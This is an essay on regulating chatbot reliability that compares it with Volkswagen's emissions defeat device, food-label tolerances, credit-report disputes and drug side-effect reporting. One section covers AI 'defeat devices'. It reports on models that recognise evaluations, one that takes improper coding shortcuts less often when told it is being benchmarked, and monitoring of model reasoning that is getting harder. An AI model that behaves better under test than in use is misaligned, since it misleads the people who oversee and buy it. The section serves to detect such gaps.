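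Daly and Krisher (2015) of the Associated Press wrote that Volkswagen's software fooled the EPA for seven years. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, as Ferrara recounts in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026). Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, in addition to its settlements over the cars.

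A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA sent carmakers a letter telling them to expect extra tests under any conditions likely in normal use (Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). The letter did not describe the extra tests, which made it harder to program a car to pass them. The EPA also kept the standard laboratory test.

In September 2017, the European Union began requiring road tests for new car models, in which portable equipment measures the exhaust as the car drives. Traffic, hills and weather affect the results, so the EU at first let diesel cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. It later cut this to 1.43 times.

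An AI regulator could likewise combine two kinds of test. A fixed test would let buyers compare models, and varied, unannounced questions would show whether the models do as well on questions outside it.

### AI models that recognise a test

Ferrara argues that AI systems can contain defeat devices too, and sets three conditions:

1. Something about the input distinguishes a test from ordinary use.
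2. The system behaves differently when that feature is present, and nobody has disclosed this.
3. The difference improves the test result, so that average score in tests − average score in use ≥ Δ, where Δ is some amount above zero.

A model that openly refuses a question because it looks like a test does not meet the second condition, and one that simply does worse on unfamiliar questions does not have a defeat device either.

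A company can create such a gap by submitting a special version of its model. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' preferences. It briefly came second, but Meta released a different version to the public. An examiner could prevent this by testing through an ordinary customer's account.

A gap that nobody planned is harder to prevent. Volkswagen's engineers had to write their software, but Ferrara argues that a model can pick up similar behaviour in training. Recent models recognise many tests. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The problem is not confined to American companies, as Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports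 that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

But recognising a test only matters if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment that tempts models to take improper shortcuts. It took them in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

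OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. It found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and the right purpose and a wrong one moved its results in opposite directions.

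In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, Anthropic linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company said little about how those choices changed or by how much.

None of these studies measured factual errors. A model gains no new facts by recognising that it is being tested, which limits how far it can inflate its accuracy. It could still reason for longer and recall more of what it has stored. It could also decline to answer more often, which would lower its hallucination rate without increasing its knowledge. A regulator should therefore be more suspicious of a surprisingly low hallucination rate than of high accuracy.

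Ferrara suggests looking for defeat devices by changing one feature of the input at a time. An examiner might put 1,000 questions in exam format, then ask the same questions in the style of casual messages. If a model got 5% wrong in the first set and 12% in the second, the difference would be far too large to be chance. Buyers would learn that the 5% figure didn't describe ordinary use, and the examiner would have a reason to investigate. The difference wouldn't prove that the model had detected the exam, because the casual wording might be harder to understand.

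The examiner could also look for signs of recognition in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. ifeng reports that, with no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six. AISI still thinks monitoring is useful, especially for behaviour that takes a lot of reasoning.

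The comparison with cars is imperfect. A researcher can test a car in normal use by driving it on a public road, but an examiner's questions to a model are always slightly artificial, and a good enough model may detect that it is being tested. Checking a sample of real conversations would avoid this but raise the same privacy problems as detectors.

Volkswagen also clearly meant to cheat, which helped prosecutors. Ferrara's definition doesn't depend on intent, so a regulator could act on an unexplained gap without proving that the company meant to cheat. But if tests can make models look worse as well as better, gaps will often be unintentional, so requiring the company to publish both figures would make more sense than an automatic fine.

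### Food labels and the margin for error

US food law limits how far a label may be from the food's actual contents, but mostly doesn't limit how many calories a snack may contain. A food may have up to 20% more calories, sugar or salt than its label states. Naturally occurring vitamins must reach at least 80% of the stated amount, and added vitamins must reach all of it. Inspectors combine samples from 12 packages so that one unusual package doesn't decide the result.

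A disclosure rule for AI could work the same way. Suppose a provider declares that its model gets 8% of the questions on a named test wrong. With a 20% margin, the model would fail a later check only if it got more than 9.6% wrong. If the provider and the regulator each used 3,000 comparable questions, an honest provider would fail by bad luck only about 1% of the time. But if the declared rate were 1%, the limit would be 1.2%, and an honest provider would fail more than a fifth of the time. Very reliable models would need a longer test or a wider margin.

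The American experience also shows that a food label is of little use if nobody checks it. Shen, Liu and colleagues report in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The modern label had only just become compulsory, so some companies may still have been adjusting. But the FDA and the Department of Agriculture then stopped random sampling, so it is hard to know whether labels have improved. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

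Shen and colleagues call this distance between the rule and its enforcement the "enforcement gap". They recommend giving one agency clear responsibility, enough money, and penalties that match the size of the violation. California's law on disclosing AI training data names no agency to enforce it. Penalties there can reach $2,500 per violation, compared with up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the EU AI Act's transparency rules. A company that fears copyright lawsuits could easily decide that paying the Californian fine is cheaper than disclosing its training data.

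Private lawsuits have only partly filled the gap in food law. Consumers cannot sue under the federal labelling laws, though some sue under state law. Competitors can sue over misleading labels, as the juice company POM Wonderful did when Coca-Cola sold a drink as pomegranate and blueberry. AI companies would have the expertise and motive to check one another in this way, but they would have little reason to check a small provider that took none of their customers.

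A false error rate should be easier to expose than a false disclosure of the kind Shen and colleagues study. Outsiders can't tell from a model's answers whether the company had permission to use its training data, but they can check its error rate if they have suitable questions and access to the model. Artificial Analysis already tests many models without legal powers. A small public budget for random checks could therefore achieve more with AI than it did with vitamins.

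Labels can also change a product in unwanted ways. After US law required companies to list sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it, because companies risked little by declaring too much. An AI provider that faced penalties only for overstating reliability might similarly declare a much higher error rate than it had measured. Buyers would then struggle to tell whether a high declared rate meant a poor model or a cautious company. A regulator could prevent this by requiring providers to report the rate they measured instead of an upper limit.

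Published figures may not influence many ordinary users. Shen and colleagues point out that American home buyers receive about 50 different disclosure forms, and that most buyers can't absorb them. Shen's group would design disclosures for journalists, academics and charities, who can explain them to everyone else.

The larger difference is that a model's error rate depends on what people ask, while a packet of biscuits has the same contents whoever buys it. An accurate label based on tax questions would therefore be of little use to a nurse.

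### Credit reports and the right to dispute

Three companies hold credit files on about 200 million Americans, using information from around 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and other organizations. A false entry can prevent someone from getting a loan, much as a chatbot's false accusation can lead to someone losing a job.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, passed in 1970, requires credit reporting companies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", according to the text on govinfo, the US government's site for official documents. The aim is demanding, but the standard applies to procedures, so a company can be wrong about a debt without breaking the law if its procedures were reasonable. Courts have had to decide what counts as reasonable, as they are starting to do for chatbots.

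The Act also gives people a way to find and correct errors. If a lender or employer rejects someone because of a credit report, it must tell them. They can then get a free copy of the report and dispute anything inaccurate, according to FTC testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee. The credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate and must delete what it can't verify. Since 1996 the lender that supplied the information has had to investigate disputes too.

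The requirement to notify people would help a job applicant who would otherwise never learn that a recruiter asked a chatbot about him. A law could require a recruiter who rejects someone partly because of an AI answer to tell that person and give them the text of the answer. The duty would fall on the recruiter, so it would work even if the provider never saw the conversation.

The FTC tested how accurate credit reports are by recruiting 1,001 people who resembled the general public. An assistant went through their reports with them, 2,968 in all, and encouraged them to dispute any error that might affect their credit, according to the FTC's announcement. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) gives the results:

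| What counts as an error | People affected |
|---|---|
| The person identified a potentially important mistake | 26% |
| A credit company changed the report after a dispute | 21% |
| The change altered the person's credit score | 13% |
| The new score put the person in a better risk category | 5% |

The first figure is five times the last, although both describe the same reports. Even the smallest would mean that about 10 million people nationwide might have paid too much for a car loan. More than half of the people whose scores changed saw a change of fewer than 20 points, and only about one in 250 of all participants saw a change of more than 100.

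The 21% figure is only an approximate measure of false reports, because a credit company may delete a true entry it can't verify or keep a false one. The FTC later interviewed 121 people whose disputes had left at least one entry unchanged. About 31% accepted that the company was right. The rest still thought something was wrong, and half of those had decided to give up the dispute. Forty percent of the 121 said the company had never told them the result.

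The FTC checked 202 people's corrected credit reports a year later and found that a deleted entry had returned in only two. Corrections to chatbots might not last as well, because a provider can replace the whole model, and the new one may repeat a falsehood that a filter or an extra instruction had stopped. A right to dispute AI statements would therefore need to require the provider to test reported errors again whenever it changes the model.

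The study took place about four decades after the Act. It shows that many errors can remain despite a duty of reasonable care and a right to dispute, though it doesn't measure how many there would have been without the law.

Researchers could run a similar study of chatbots by recruiting 1,000 people, helping them ask chatbots about themselves and their own line of work, and having an independent expert settle disagreements. The study would include many questions that a public test leaves out. Most private individuals would probably get few answers about themselves, so the study would need extra people with some public profile.

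Credit reports differ from chatbots in three ways. A credit company keeps a file, so it can find a false entry, trace it to a lender and correct it once. A chatbot composes each answer anew, so a falsehood may appear for one user but not for the next. People also know whether they missed a loan payment, while chatbot users often can't judge whether an answer is true. Finally, every credit file is about a person who has a reason to check it, but nobody has the same reason to check the date a chatbot gives for a medieval battle.

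### Drug trials and missing reports of side effects

A drug company tests a new medicine on volunteers, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. The regulator then decides whether the benefits outweigh the harms for a particular illness. It can't set one acceptable rate of side effects for all drugs, since patients will reasonably tolerate more from a cancer treatment than from a headache pill.

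Drug trials miss rare side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including no cases. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 will have the side effect. Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023) note in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, a study of Ghana's monitoring system, that reactions can occur with any medicine even after extensive trials. Regulators therefore collect reports from doctors, patients and companies after approval.

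Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to the regulator. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries that found a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. At that rate, the regulator would learn of six of the 100 cases.

It couldn't estimate the true number by multiplying the reports by a fixed factor, because reporting rates vary too much. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of cases were in the national reporting system. At one Australian centre, doctors or others had reported about 72% of 81 severe skin reactions. One report could therefore represent about 25 cases in the first setting and about 1.4 in the second.

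Trends in reports can mislead for the same reason. Ghana received 13 reports per million people in 2012 and 126 in 2018, but its medicines surely didn't become ten times as dangerous. Reports of serious reactions in the United States rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, much faster than prescriptions. This may be because more people were harmed or because doctors became more willing to report harm. Companies can also distort the record, and *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes cases in which they disguised the reactions they reported.

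Complaints about chatbots would probably be an even worse measure. Patients usually notice a rash, though they may not know its cause, but a user who reads a wrong date usually won't realize it is wrong. If one provider received 1,000 complaints and another 200, the first might have a less accurate model, more users or a more visible complaint button.

Complaints are still worth collecting because they can reveal errors that no examiner would think to test for, such as the false murder accusation that Arve Hjalmar Holmen complained about. But a regulator should use them to decide what to investigate, not to estimate error rates. The 94% figure came from comparing voluntary reports with closer monitoring in hospitals and general practices. Someone could make the same comparison for a chatbot by thoroughly checking a random sample of its answers. If 2% of a million answers were wrong and users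 had complained about 400 of those errors, only one error in 50 would have led to a complaint.

Two differences limit the comparison with drugs. A drug keeps the same formula for decades, so evidence about it accumulates, but a provider may withdraw a model before researchers have finished studying it. Factual tests also measure only whether answers are right, whereas drug trials measure what happens to patients. A model might make more mistakes than a medical textbook and still leave patients better off if they would never have opened the textbook, but only a trial that followed the patients could show that.

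### Which rules need a fixed use or a unit of error

Several of these methods would work without anyone deciding what a general-purpose model is for. An examiner can send unannounced questions through ordinary accounts, as the broadcasters' audit in effect did. A person can dispute a false accusation whether it appeared in a job reference or a poem. Random checks of real answers can estimate how often a model is wrong for its users, whatever they ask. A margin for error can apply to any figure a provider declares, as long as the provider names the test.

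A single pass mark is much harder to transfer to general-purpose models because they have no fixed use. Emissions limits work because people use cars to drive, and a drug regulator can weigh benefits against harms because it approves the drug for a named illness.

Drug law suggests a partial answer. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for illnesses it wasn't approved to treat, but its manufacturer generally may not advertise it for those uses. A law could similarly let people ask a model anything while barring its provider from advertising it for medical or legal advice without suitable tests. This would do little about a provider that advertised no particular use and relied on users to ask medical questions anyway.

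The other obstacle is that nobody has agreed on how to count errors. A laboratory can weigh the nitrogen oxides from an exhaust pipe, but a long answer can be partly right. Suppose one model writes answers of five statements and makes one error in every four answers. Another writes 40 statements each time and makes one error in every answer:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing an error | 25% | 100% |
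| Statements that are false | 5% | 2.5% |

The model with short answers looks four times as reliable by the first measure and half as reliable by the second. Neither measure accounts for how serious the errors are. The FTC's figures for credit reports ranged from 26% to 5% depending on how serious an error had to be to count.

A regulator could choose one unit, as the FDA did when it decided to combine 12 packages, but companies would adjust their models to suit it. They would shorten answers to meet a limit on errors per answer, or add facts that are easy to get right to meet a limit per statement. Testing answers of a fixed length would reduce this problem, but the result would apply only to answers of about that length.
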